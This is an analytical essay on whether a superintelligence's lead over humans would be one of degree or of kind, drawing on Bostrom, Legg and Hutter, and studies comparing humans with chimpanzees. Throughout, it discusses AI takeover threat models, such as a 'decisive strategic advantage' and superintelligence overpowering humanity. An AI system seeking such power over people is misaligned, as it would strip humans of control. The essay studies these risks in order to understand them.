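# Whether a gap in intelligence becomes a difference in kind

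## What a difference in kind would be

A superintelligence is a mind, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds human beings in nearly every kind of thinking. I. J. Good, a mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing, wrote in 1965 that a machine that outdid every human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). People who accept that such minds are possible still disagree about what the gap would be like. It might be a difference of degree, in which both sides can do the same things but one does them faster, more cheaply or more reliably, or it might become a difference in kind, in which the stronger mind does things that people cannot do, follow or resist.

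Existing definitions differ on whether an intelligence greater than ours would be different in kind. According to *AI as IA* (2025), a text on using AI to enhance humans, writers typically explain superintelligence as general human intelligence and then "more of the same". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reserves the word "ultraintelligence" for an AI that surpasses people "both qualitatively and quantitatively" and can also improve its own design. It does not explain what "qualitatively" adds.

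### The claim in steps

Few writers set out the move from degree to kind as an argument. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

1. Better abstractions make learning faster. A learner with one concept that covers a thousand cases need not learn them one by one.
2. Faster learning makes a mind better at reaching its goals.
3. Success brings resources such as money, tools and helpers, and some of these go back into learning.
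4. Each round therefore starts from a larger lead than the last, and a modest gap widens.
5. Once the gap is wide enough, it is a difference in kind.

Most of this is empirical. The link from abstraction to learning seems to hold for humans but may not for machines. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, relays an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and give out so little information per second. A machine that can exchange information much faster may not need such abstractions, and so may never acquire them. Whether success provides the resources for more learning also depends on circumstances. It does not for a clever employee whose employer keeps the profits.

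The widening in step 4 depends on how fast each learner improves. If one learner improves by 10% a round and another by 12%, the second is about two and a half times as good after 50 rounds and about 37 times as good after 200. If each gain takes more effort than the last, the lead may grow slowly or stall. Genewein and colleagues describe accelerating and decelerating forces "racing against each other", and say the difference between them is hard to measure early on.

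Even a ratio of 37 between two learners does not establish a difference in kind, because they could still be doing the same things. That conclusion also requires an account of what counts as a difference in kind and evidence that a real gap qualifies.

### A measure of intelligence

The argument treats intelligence as something that comes in amounts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to make that precise in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Agent and environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the agent's whole goal is to collect reward. Its score is

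$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. The agent is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward. A board game against a given opponent is one example.
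- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

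The score is a weighted sum of an agent's performance over all these environments, with simple ones counting most. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the rule to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter also want the measure to reflect how quickly an agent adapts, because blind trial and error might eventually solve almost anything. Under this definition, faster learning therefore means better pursuit of goals almost by construction.

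Specialized systems score badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, excels in one complicated environment, which has a tiny weight in the score, and fails elsewhere. An agent that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would outscore it. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because $K$ is not computable, so the measure is more useful for reasoning about intelligence than for testing it.

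Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, call the scale a continuum. They nevertheless want artificial superintelligence to mean "a clear step change" above the human level. The two statements are compatible. Water cools smoothly, degree by degree, and at one point on the thermometer it becomes ice, which will bear a person's weight. A continuous scale for the cause does not settle whether the effects are gradual. (Nor does the comparison give any reason to expect a freezing point in intelligence.)

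*Universal Intelligence* contains a better example of a difference in kind than ice, although Legg and Hutter use it for another purpose. In one toy environment, an agent earns reward only when its action differs from its previous one, so the best strategy is to alternate between "up" and "down". The simple table-keeping agent cannot learn this however long it plays, because its table doesn't record its previous action. A version with a slightly longer memory can learn it. The two agents may score close together on the universal scale, even though only one of them can learn this task.

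*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) also uses a numerical measure to draw a sharp line between memorising and knowing, its central distinction. As the range of possible inputs grows without bound, a quantity called intelligence density goes to zero for a system that has only memorised, and increases without limit for one that knows its domain. For example, a printed multiplication table and long multiplication work equally well for small numbers, but only long multiplication works for numbers beyond the table.

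### Capability and power

Capability is what a system can get done on a stated class of tasks. Power is control over outcomes in the world, and it depends not only on capability but also on resources, numbers, position and knowledge. Bostrom's argument connects the two with a separate premise. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a rebuttal of his book, reconstructs this premise as the claim that a system with enough of an intelligence advantage gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a technological lead large enough for world domination.

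A game described by Legg and Hutter shows why the premise needs defending. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering "yes" wins the note and "no" loses it, so by the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes. In that round, unknown to the player, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. For Legg and Hutter, intelligence lies in choosing what is most likely to succeed given what one knows, and a less intelligent player can still do better in a single case.

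Their measure also puts every agent in the same environments with the same actions available, whereas real rivals start with different military and financial resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but they concede in an online supplement, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power. Genewein and colleagues add that even a superintelligence would face limits from physics and the difficulty of computation.

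### Bostrom's three forms

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes three forms of superintelligence from Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind does, "but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

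Quality of intelligence has no unit of measurement, unlike speed or the number of minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, uses the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel are only a bit quicker than one. It is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean. Greater speed alone may not feel like a change to those who have it. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, and Genewein and colleagues describe digital minds in an accelerating virtual world for whom the only visible change might be that the physical world slows down.

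Bostrom uses "superintelligence of quality" to mean a mind that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. He points to the gap between humans and other animals, and to people who lack one particular mental ability that others have. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) shortens this to "does what humans can't". Some readers fairly complain that the wording of this definition, his third, is circular because it relies on the phrase "qualitatively smarter". *Don't Fear the Reaper* goes further and says that he never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify.

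Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach makes "can't" harder to define. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is suited to doing itself, but they have the same indirect reach because any of them could eventually build the others. *Human ≠ AGI* argues similarly that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) already is a superintelligence because it could achieve all three forms. Applied to people, this reasoning would rule out any difference in kind, because if humans can build a superintelligence, everything it does is within their indirect reach. Genewein and colleagues notice this loophole and exclude it as against the spirit of the term. To be useful, "cannot" has to refer to what the weaker party can do with the time and means it actually has.

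### Four tests

The literature has no agreed list of criteria. The four in the table are a working set for comparing cases, and a gap counts as a difference in kind if it meets at least one.

| Test | A gap passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | the stronger party completes tasks that the weaker cannot complete with any time and resources it could realistically have | People with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune that others know at once |
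| Jump | performance rises abruptly while the underlying ability rises smoothly | A memory span grows from five digits to six to seven; at repeating a seven-digit number, the results are failure, failure, success |
| Understanding | the weaker party cannot grasp what the stronger does, even after an explanation | A dog at the vet's cannot learn what the injection is for |
| Outcome | the stronger party wins almost every contest, even from a large material disadvantage | A chess master gives a beginner a queen's start and still wins |

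A gap in intelligence can easily pass one of these tests and fail the other. The gap between a chess master and a beginner passes the outcome test but fails the understanding test, because the beginner can follow most of the winning moves once somebody explains them. A mathematician may have a proof that none of her neighbours could ever understand and still lose a local election to any of them. That gap passes the understanding test but fails the outcome test, at least in that contest.

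Quantity of work alone can also be enough to pass the new-tasks test. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for superintelligence at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, which is more than 100,000 years of skilled work. No individual could do that much, so such a group passes the test against a single person, even though each step might be one that the person could do or follow. The group does not pass against humanity as a whole, which can supply the people, so a claim of a difference in kind is incomplete unless it specifies the weaker party.

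### Where the disagreement lies

Yudkowsky and Soares think a qualitative gap could open between people and machines. They agree that intelligence is not a single number, but reply that the same is true of animal intelligence and that humans still outclass chimpanzees by a margin they call "clear and qualitative". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the claim requires a single scale, though it leaves open what "qualitative" means. Their examples, the Moon landing and human dominance over chimpanzees, concern new tasks and outcomes. They do not bear directly on whether the change was abrupt or whether the weaker side could understand it.

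The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object much more strongly to a single scale. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman in some domains, worse than people in others, and prone, even where it excels, to errors that few humans would make. They hold that general intelligence is a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, and that any formula that combines these into one figure is arbitrary. One formula may rate a system at 3.56 while an equally plausible one gives a very different figure. Unless intelligences can be ranked in a single order, the famous exponential curve of intelligence has nothing to plot on its vertical axis.

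Legg and Hutter can reply that their weights come from program length, not from anyone's opinion of which tasks matter. But some arbitrariness remains, because program length depends on the choice of reference computer. Switching to another computer can add a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. Even so, each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two, so ten bits change it about a thousandfold.

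If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the problem is with step 4, which describes a single growing lead. The four tests still work, because one can apply them to a stated class of tasks. A system could then be superior in kind to humans at some tasks and inferior in kind at others. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) describes two extremes across 20 domains: a "savant" that beats humans in only two, and a superintelligence that beats them in all but three. A strange intelligence could fall anywhere between these, and whether it or humans prevailed would depend on which domains the contest involved. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that a system that fails at something obvious may still have outstanding general intelligence.

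Other sceptics accept that the leap from apes to humans was a difference in kind but deny that another such leap is possible. They argue that people can already carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

A common view in online debates about AI risk is that it hardly matters whether a gap is called one of kind or of degree. An AI that thought in human ways, but thousands of times faster and in millions of copies, could be as dangerous as one with thoughts beyond human comprehension. A medieval lord facing someone who can make gunpowder is in serious trouble, whether or not he could have learned the chemistry. This seems right about danger, so proving that a gap is only one of degree would not show that it is safe. The distinction still matters for what people could do about the gap. Enough time, staff and tools can make up for a difference of degree, but not for a gap that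 passes the new-tasks test. If a gap passes the understanding test, asking the stronger party to explain itself will not help either.

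## Humans and chimpanzees

Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives. Their line and ours split about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and a human brain is roughly three times the size of a great ape's. The difference in what the species have achieved looks far bigger. Humans have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees' survival in the wild now depends largely on human decisions. Writers on AI risk often draw the lesson that AI will be to us as we are to chimpanzees.

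That sentence can be read as a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that a gap of this size is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares use it this way in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, against people who expect bottlenecks to stop AI near the human level. The strong claim is that a mind somewhat better than ours would open another such gap above us. This depends on what separated humans from chimpanzees. If a bigger brain was enough, a bigger artificial brain might have a similar effect, but if the cause was something that can happen only once, the human case gives no reason to expect another gap.

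### The same tests for apes and toddlers

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compares two explanations of human cleverness. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain makes humans better at everything, from remembering to planning. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, humans evolved particular skills for learning from other people and communicating with them, and most of their other abilities come from what children then learn from those around them. If the general intelligence hypothesis is right, a small child should outperform an ape by about the same margin on every kind of task. If the cultural intelligence hypothesis is right, there should be an age, before any schooling, when children are no better than apes at tasks involving objects but already well ahead at social tasks.

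The team tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, all living in African and Indonesian sanctuaries, and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each of them worked through 16 tasks over three to five hours. The physical tasks concerned space, quantities and causes, and the social tasks concerned copying, communication and reading other people's intentions. These are some of the results, as the share of trials each group got right:

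| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Keeping track of a reward that changes places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Working out from a noise where a reward is | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what a person was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
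| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues took this as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis and no support for the general intelligence hypothesis.

The researchers acknowledge some complications that the averages hide. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about causes, so the special human skill might be a grasp of hidden causes in general, with other people's intentions as one example. Lucky guesses were possible on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, and such guesses by the weaker group make a gap look smaller than it is. Humans also designed and ran all the tests. Earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no sign that apes did better with a partner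 of their own species, but domestic dogs do better than chimpanzees on such tasks and worse on the physical ones. Since dogs have been bred to live with people, a high social score may partly reflect being suited to human company.

Other animals have since taken the same battery. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that their results were largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same for ravens. Either brain size matters little for these tasks or the tasks are too coarse to detect its effects. Since ravens perform about as well as chimpanzees on the battery, and chimpanzees match toddlers on half the items, the results cannot by themselves explain human achievements such as the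 Moon landing, and most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees must open after the age of two and a half.

### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

In one famous experiment, a chimpanzee seemed to beat people at a memory task. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the animal had to touch the squares in numerical order. The shortest display lasted 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen. Nine university students did worse as the display got shorter. Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, did about equally well at every duration and got roughly 79% right at the shortest, while none of the students came close to that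 score. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average.

Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. According to Live Science's *Chimps Have Better Short-term Memory Than Humans*, Matsuzawa later told an audience that all six chimpanzees could remember the place and order of nine digits, which he said an ordinary person could not do.

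However, the chimpanzees had practised far more than the students. Ayumu had long experience of similar tasks and then did ten test sessions of 50 trials, while each student did only one session. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Two people is a tiny sample, but even one is enough to disprove the claim that humans can't match him. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans, though essays on AI still repeat the claim. It does show that at least one chimpanzee could take in five items at a glance about as well as a practised human.

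### Darwin and his critics

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference between human and animal minds was "one of degree and not of kind", but he also called the gap between even the least developed human mind and the most advanced ape's "enormous" (quoted in Penn, 2011, *why are we so odd?!*). Most comparative psychologists have agreed that the difference is one of degree, and over several decades they have found simpler versions of many supposedly unique human abilities in other animals.

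*Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that this research has missed a real break between human and animal minds. Penn and his co-authors accept that animals are good at learning relations they can perceive, such as the likeness between two things. Humans can also compare the relations themselves. Even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and his co-authors think that only humans reason by the role each thing plays rather than how it looks, and that this ability underlies human language, causal explanation and talk about other minds.

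Their hardest task was to explain away experiments that animals had passed. In one standard test the animal sees a sample pair and has to choose another pair that matches it in sameness or difference. After AA it should pick BB and not CD, and after EF it should pick GH and not JJ. Apes can do this with pairs, while baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger arrays. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could succeed without any concept of sameness if it just judged how varied each display is. A common measure of variety is Shannon entropy,

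$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the items that are of type $i$. A display of identical items has an entropy of zero, however many there are. Sixteen different items have an entropy of 4 bits, but two different items have only 1 bit, which is harder to tell from zero. An animal that relies on variety should therefore cope well with large displays and start to fail when a "different" display shrinks to two items.

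Penn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Fagot and colleagues (2001) tested two baboons and two people. All four learned to match arrays of 16 icons. When the sample was reduced to two icons, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but their performance fell to chance when the icons differed. The same right answer can come from different kinds of thinking, so passing a test does not prove that an animal has the concept a human would use.

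This criticism of the tests is strong, but it makes the larger conclusion harder to support. Penn and colleagues say that these tests could not, even in principle, show that an animal has the abstract concept of sameness, yet they also claim that the research as a whole provides "compelling evidence of an absence" of higher reasoning in animals. If passing a test cannot show that an animal has the concept, failing it does little to show that the animal lacks it, so the baboons' failure mainly shows how two baboons approached one problem.

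The journal printed replies from other researchers alongside the article. Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, describes most of them as vigorously opposed to it, and several pointed to flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals may lack the early experiences on which relational thought depends and might reason better if they had them. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that the gap looks like a break only because all our nearest relatives, the other hominids, have died out. If several of those species were still alive, the difference might look gradual.

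In their reply, Penn and colleagues concluded that their hypothesis was closer to Darwin's views than to those of many of their contemporaries. This fits their central claim, which is that humans and animals differ in the degree to which they can approximate a physical symbol system, a system that combines symbols according to rules, as a computer program does. A difference of degree in the mechanism can accompany a sharp difference in what it can do, and some of the disagreement comes from using one word for both.

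More recent studies have shortened the list of things that only humans do. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported in *Science* that chimpanzees revise their beliefs sensibly. The animals received a clue about which of two boxes held food, then a clue that favoured the other box. They tended to switch when the second clue was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. In the same journal that year, Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls, with one call modifying the meaning of another, roughly as "bad" does in "bad dancer". This is more than most linguists had expected from apes, but it is still much simpler than an analogy or a sentence with another sentence inside it.

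### How a little more can become something new

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi reject the search for one special human faculty. They think humans have more of a general resource, information capacity, which is the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. Even if the brain's mechanisms are the same in both species, extra capacity produces abilities that the smaller mind lacks.

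Their simplest example is the pattern ABAB, and it works like this:

1. A learner who can hold three items sees A, then AB, then ABA. Nothing has repeated as a unit yet, so there is no pattern to find.
2. A learner who can hold four items has all of ABAB in view and can notice that AB occurs twice.
3. Noticing it helps only if the rule is shorter than the thing it describes. For very short strings it usually isn't, and even a perfect learner would do best to memorise them. Cantlon and Piantadosi checked this with a computer model that compared every possible sequence with the shortest program that would produce it. Useful rules began to appear once the learner could hold about four or five items.
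4. A learner with the rule can continue the sequence for as long as anyone likes and can recognise CDCD as another case of it.

One or two extra places in memory have therefore turned a learner that can only memorise into one that can generalise. Many other interesting abilities also seem to require holding four items in memory. The analogy "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" has four terms, and someone who can keep only three in mind cannot check it.

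A similar mathematical result proves that a smooth increase in memory can produce a jump in ability. If a computer reads an input $n$ symbols long and its working memory grows more slowly than $\log(\log n)$, it can recognise only the simplest class of patterns, those that a machine with a fixed number of memory states can handle. It cannot check, for instance, whether a string of a's is followed by exactly as many b's. More memory doesn't widen this class until it reaches the $\log(\log n)$ threshold, which rises so slowly that in base 2 it only goes from about 4 to about 5 as the input grows from a million symbols to a billion. The result doesn't show whether any animal brain is near such a threshold, and Cantlon and Piantadosi concede that experiments on the patterns animals can recognise have given mixed results.

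Cantlon and Piantadosi have stronger evidence that species differ in capacity. In one kind of experiment, subjects have to pick the odd object out of three. Chimpanzees reached 90% accuracy after 2,208 trials and monkeys after 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. (By Cantlon and Piantadosi's own numbers, the younger children needed less than a tenth as many trials as the chimpanzees, although their paper says a fifth.) People can remember more than 2,500 new pictures after a five-hour session, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000.

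In one comparison, a child and a bonobo had similar experience of language from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it could express. It could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", so it had some grasp of word order. It had trouble with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", where the grammar is no harder but there is more to remember at once. These mistakes fit a shortage of capacity better than the lack of a language faculty.

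One problem for the theory is that Herrmann's toddlers and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, where a general advantage should have helped the children too. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that learning from others takes more capacity, because the learner has to keep up with someone else. They cite a study that used a puzzle box with up to three stages. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys copied one-stage and two-stage solutions, but only children copied three-stage ones.

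The other problem is that Ayumu could recall five numerals. If ABAB needs only four places in memory, lack of room cannot be what keeps chimpanzees from finding such patterns. Cantlon and Piantadosi themselves report that trained chimpanzees perform within the human range with five numerals, though they fall behind with six, at 65% against 80% for people. Their best defence is that recalling where five things were is easier than working out how four things relate. In the card game where players turn over two cards at a time to find pairs, chimpanzees keep track of fewer than four cards, while people keep track of about twelve. This defence may be right, but "capacity" then means something more specific than the number of items a mind can hold, and nobody can measure it directly. The mathematics does show a jump, but it is still a hypothesis that this jump explains how people came to differ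 from apes.

### What culture adds

A large brain does not do much on its own. Most readers could not make bronze, and nobody could have invented both arithmetic and numerals alone. Many researchers think the real reason for human dominance is cumulative culture, the improvement of knowledge and tools from one generation to the next. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) presents the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities over generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), a scientific article, contrasts this sharing with "innate brainpower or raw computational capacities".

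The timing supports this view. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, farming about 12,000 and writing about 5,000. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports that marks left by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe had about the same information capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, the precursor to writing that appeared in Mesopotamia more than 30,000 years later. People with brains good enough for record-keeping apparently lived for a thousand generations without cities or ploughs. Because brains hardly changed, they cannot explain the later rapid growth in human power, though they may have been a precondition for it.

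Human superiority over other apes seems to require both a human brain and inherited culture. The psychologists Tomasello and Rakoczy, quoted by Penn and colleagues, think that a child who somehow grew up alone on a desert island would differ from other apes "perhaps a little, but not very much". Penn and colleagues disagree and say the gap goes deeper than language or culture can explain. Nobody can run that experiment on a child, but researchers have tried the reverse by exposing apes to human culture. The bonobo that grew up with human language progressed only to about one word at a time, so culture cannot turn an ape into a person. A human brain is not enough either. Explorers have died in places where local people lived comfortably, because they could not quickly work out for themselves what the local people knew.

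Brains and culture have also strengthened each other. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the analogy, one reader summarises Henrich's account. Cooking and grinding made food easier to digest, so humans could manage with smaller stomachs. This left more energy for bigger brains, which could learn more culture. The argument for a difference in kind requires similar compounding, but here it took hundreds of thousands of years and was spread across many people. It can still reverse, as when some isolated populations became too small and lost the ability to make complex tools such as boats.

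If this is right, a machine with a better brain would not automatically gain the advantage over us that we gained over chimpanzees. The philosopher Vinding draws this conclusion in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* and doubts that one AI could suddenly race ahead by itself. But AI starts with a culture. Language models train on more text than any person could read, and software can copy what one system has learned to another in far less time than the twenty or thirty years it takes to train a human expert. This raises the question of degree or kind again, since it could be a new kind of culture or the old kind at higher speed.

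### Whether it could happen twice

Vinding's main argument is that no species can again take the kind of steps that separate modern humans from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language, while humans have one that can explain the history of life and the motion of the planets. Chimpanzees also have no technology that improves over generations, while humans use theirs to harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules of energy a year. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences. In this view, a better mind could only improve on what humans have done, such as by refining our physics or adding to our power stations. It could not be the first to discover that species evolve by natural selection.

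Vinding quotes a related argument from the economist Robin Hanson. Some people predict that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson replies that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, while humans are capable of it, and that our sciences of mind apply to minds much more capable than our own. The technologist Ramez Naam gives the extreme example of a computer built from all the matter of a solar system. People can already calculate how much computing it could do. They can also predict that parts of it will compete for resources and that messages between such computers will be slow, because nothing travels faster than light.

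Naam's example shows that people have a lot of general knowledge, but that it helps them little in understanding particular actions. Someone who knows the speed of light and some game theory can rule out some things the giant computer might do, just as someone who knows the rules of chess can rule out some of a grandmaster's moves. Neither can predict the next action, or necessarily explain afterwards why it was a good one. The understanding test concerns what the stronger party actually does. Hanson and Naam make a good case that humans would understand a superintelligence better than goldfish understand humans, but a much weaker one that humans would understand it well enough.

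Treating chimpanzees' ability to pass on skills and use symbols as zero is also too convenient. They do pass some skills to each other, and they learn symbols when people teach them, so their ability in both areas is small rather than absent. Any large improvement can look like the first step from nothing if one draws the line just below it. The move to breathing air, for example, might have been described as a step that could not happen twice.

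If there are more steps in intelligence like the one from chimpanzees to humans, people may be unable to name them, just as no chimpanzee could have listed writing among the abilities it lacked. This is a fair reply to anyone who says there can't be any more steps, but it doesn't show that there are some, because people would also be unable to name any if humans had already reached the top. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* argues that people look very intelligent beside other primates, but that the more informative scale runs from zero to what physics allows. That is a slightly better reason to doubt that humans have reached the top.

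The capacity theory suggests what a further step could look like, because adult humans have limits too. Most people cannot untangle "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", although it only puts one clause inside another inside a third. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that some rules and patterns are too long or too complex for humans to comprehend. A mind that could hold fifty related things at once might find such rules as easily as people find the pattern ABAB. Yet humans, unlike chimpanzees, can write things down. With a pencil, a person can untangle the sentence about the senator in a few seconds, and some philosophers hold that with enough paper and time a person could follow any computation. I put more weight on the human limits than Vinding does, but writing weakens the analogy where the capacity theory would otherwise support it best.

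### A sample of one

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* opens with the objection that the analogy rests on a single pair of species. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but they have not driven the leopards out or reshaped the forest to suit themselves, and leopards sometimes kill them. The cleverest animal in a region does not generally control it. If power grew steadily with intelligence, there should be many lesser versions of human dominance in nature.

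The leopard example counts against the idea that any lead in intelligence brings control. It fits much better with a threshold, below which extra intelligence gains an animal little and above which it gains a great deal. On that reading, humans differ from chimpanzees in kind, and the open question is whether a second threshold separates people from AI. Some participants in the discussion suggest candidates, such as a mind that does not age and can copy itself. Another says that nobody knows where the next threshold is.

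One participant adds that most real conflicts differ from chess because both sides lose if they fight to the end. A stag, for example, will often give way to a rival without a fight. When two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel beats a more intelligent one who has not. The more intelligent side can lose such conflicts, but people's treatment of chimpanzees hardly fits this pattern.

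### Which tests the case passes

The gap between modern humans and chimpanzees easily passes the new-tasks test. No number of chimpanzees could write a legal code or build a radio, given any realistic amount of time and resources. However, the humans in this comparison must have a culture. A person who grew up alone could not build a radio either, and might not be able to do much that an ape could not.

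The gap between humans and chimpanzees also passes the understanding test. Apes can follow simple requests, and some have learned hundreds of symbols after years of training, but no one has successfully explained to an ape what a vaccine is for. The reason is still in dispute. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) describes that uniqueness as "poorly understood". According to *Uniquely Human Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, every human mental trait might exist in some other species, with only the combination unique to humans.

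The outcome test gives a less certain result. Humanity today would win almost any contest with chimpanzees, but it has guns, vehicles and billions of people, so it no longer starts from the material disadvantage that the test requires. Human intelligence and culture produced those advantages, but this took most of the species' history. An unarmed person who meets an angry chimpanzee is in serious danger. The case passes the test if the contest is between whole species over a long period, but not if it is between two individuals.

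On the jump test, Cantlon and Piantadosi offer a plausible mechanism by which a smooth rise in capacity could produce a sudden new ability. There is no good record of whether it did, because the species that might have shown this are extinct. The archaeological evidence mostly shows a slow build-up, with tens of thousands of years between the first systems of signs and the first writing.

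## Unequal minds and unequal power among people

Humans exceed chimpanzees in both intelligence and power, so comparing the two species cannot show how much of the power comes from the intelligence. Among people, a difference in one often occurs without a difference in the other. Some people are far cleverer than their neighbours but have no more control over events, and some peoples have conquered others who had the same native abilities.

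### Gifted children, forty years on

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, one of the longest records of what very able people go on to do, began in 1971 and was planned to run for fifty years. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes its five cohorts, which total more than 5,000 people. The study identified four of the cohorts by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an American test for students near the end of high school. An ordinary school test cannot distinguish the best child in a hundred from the best in ten thousand, because both get nearly everything right.

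*Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,650 people about four decades after they were in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning at age 13. Of these, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were attorneys at major firms or organisations. These shares are far higher than in the general population, but more than nine in ten of the group held none of these positions.

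Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. By their late thirties, 44% had doctorates, 15% had at least one patent and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016). Their ability was a hundred times rarer than that of the top 1%, but they had won tenure less than twice as often as the top 1% group. This comparison is rough, because the 320 were some fifteen years younger and the two studies may not have counted the same universities.

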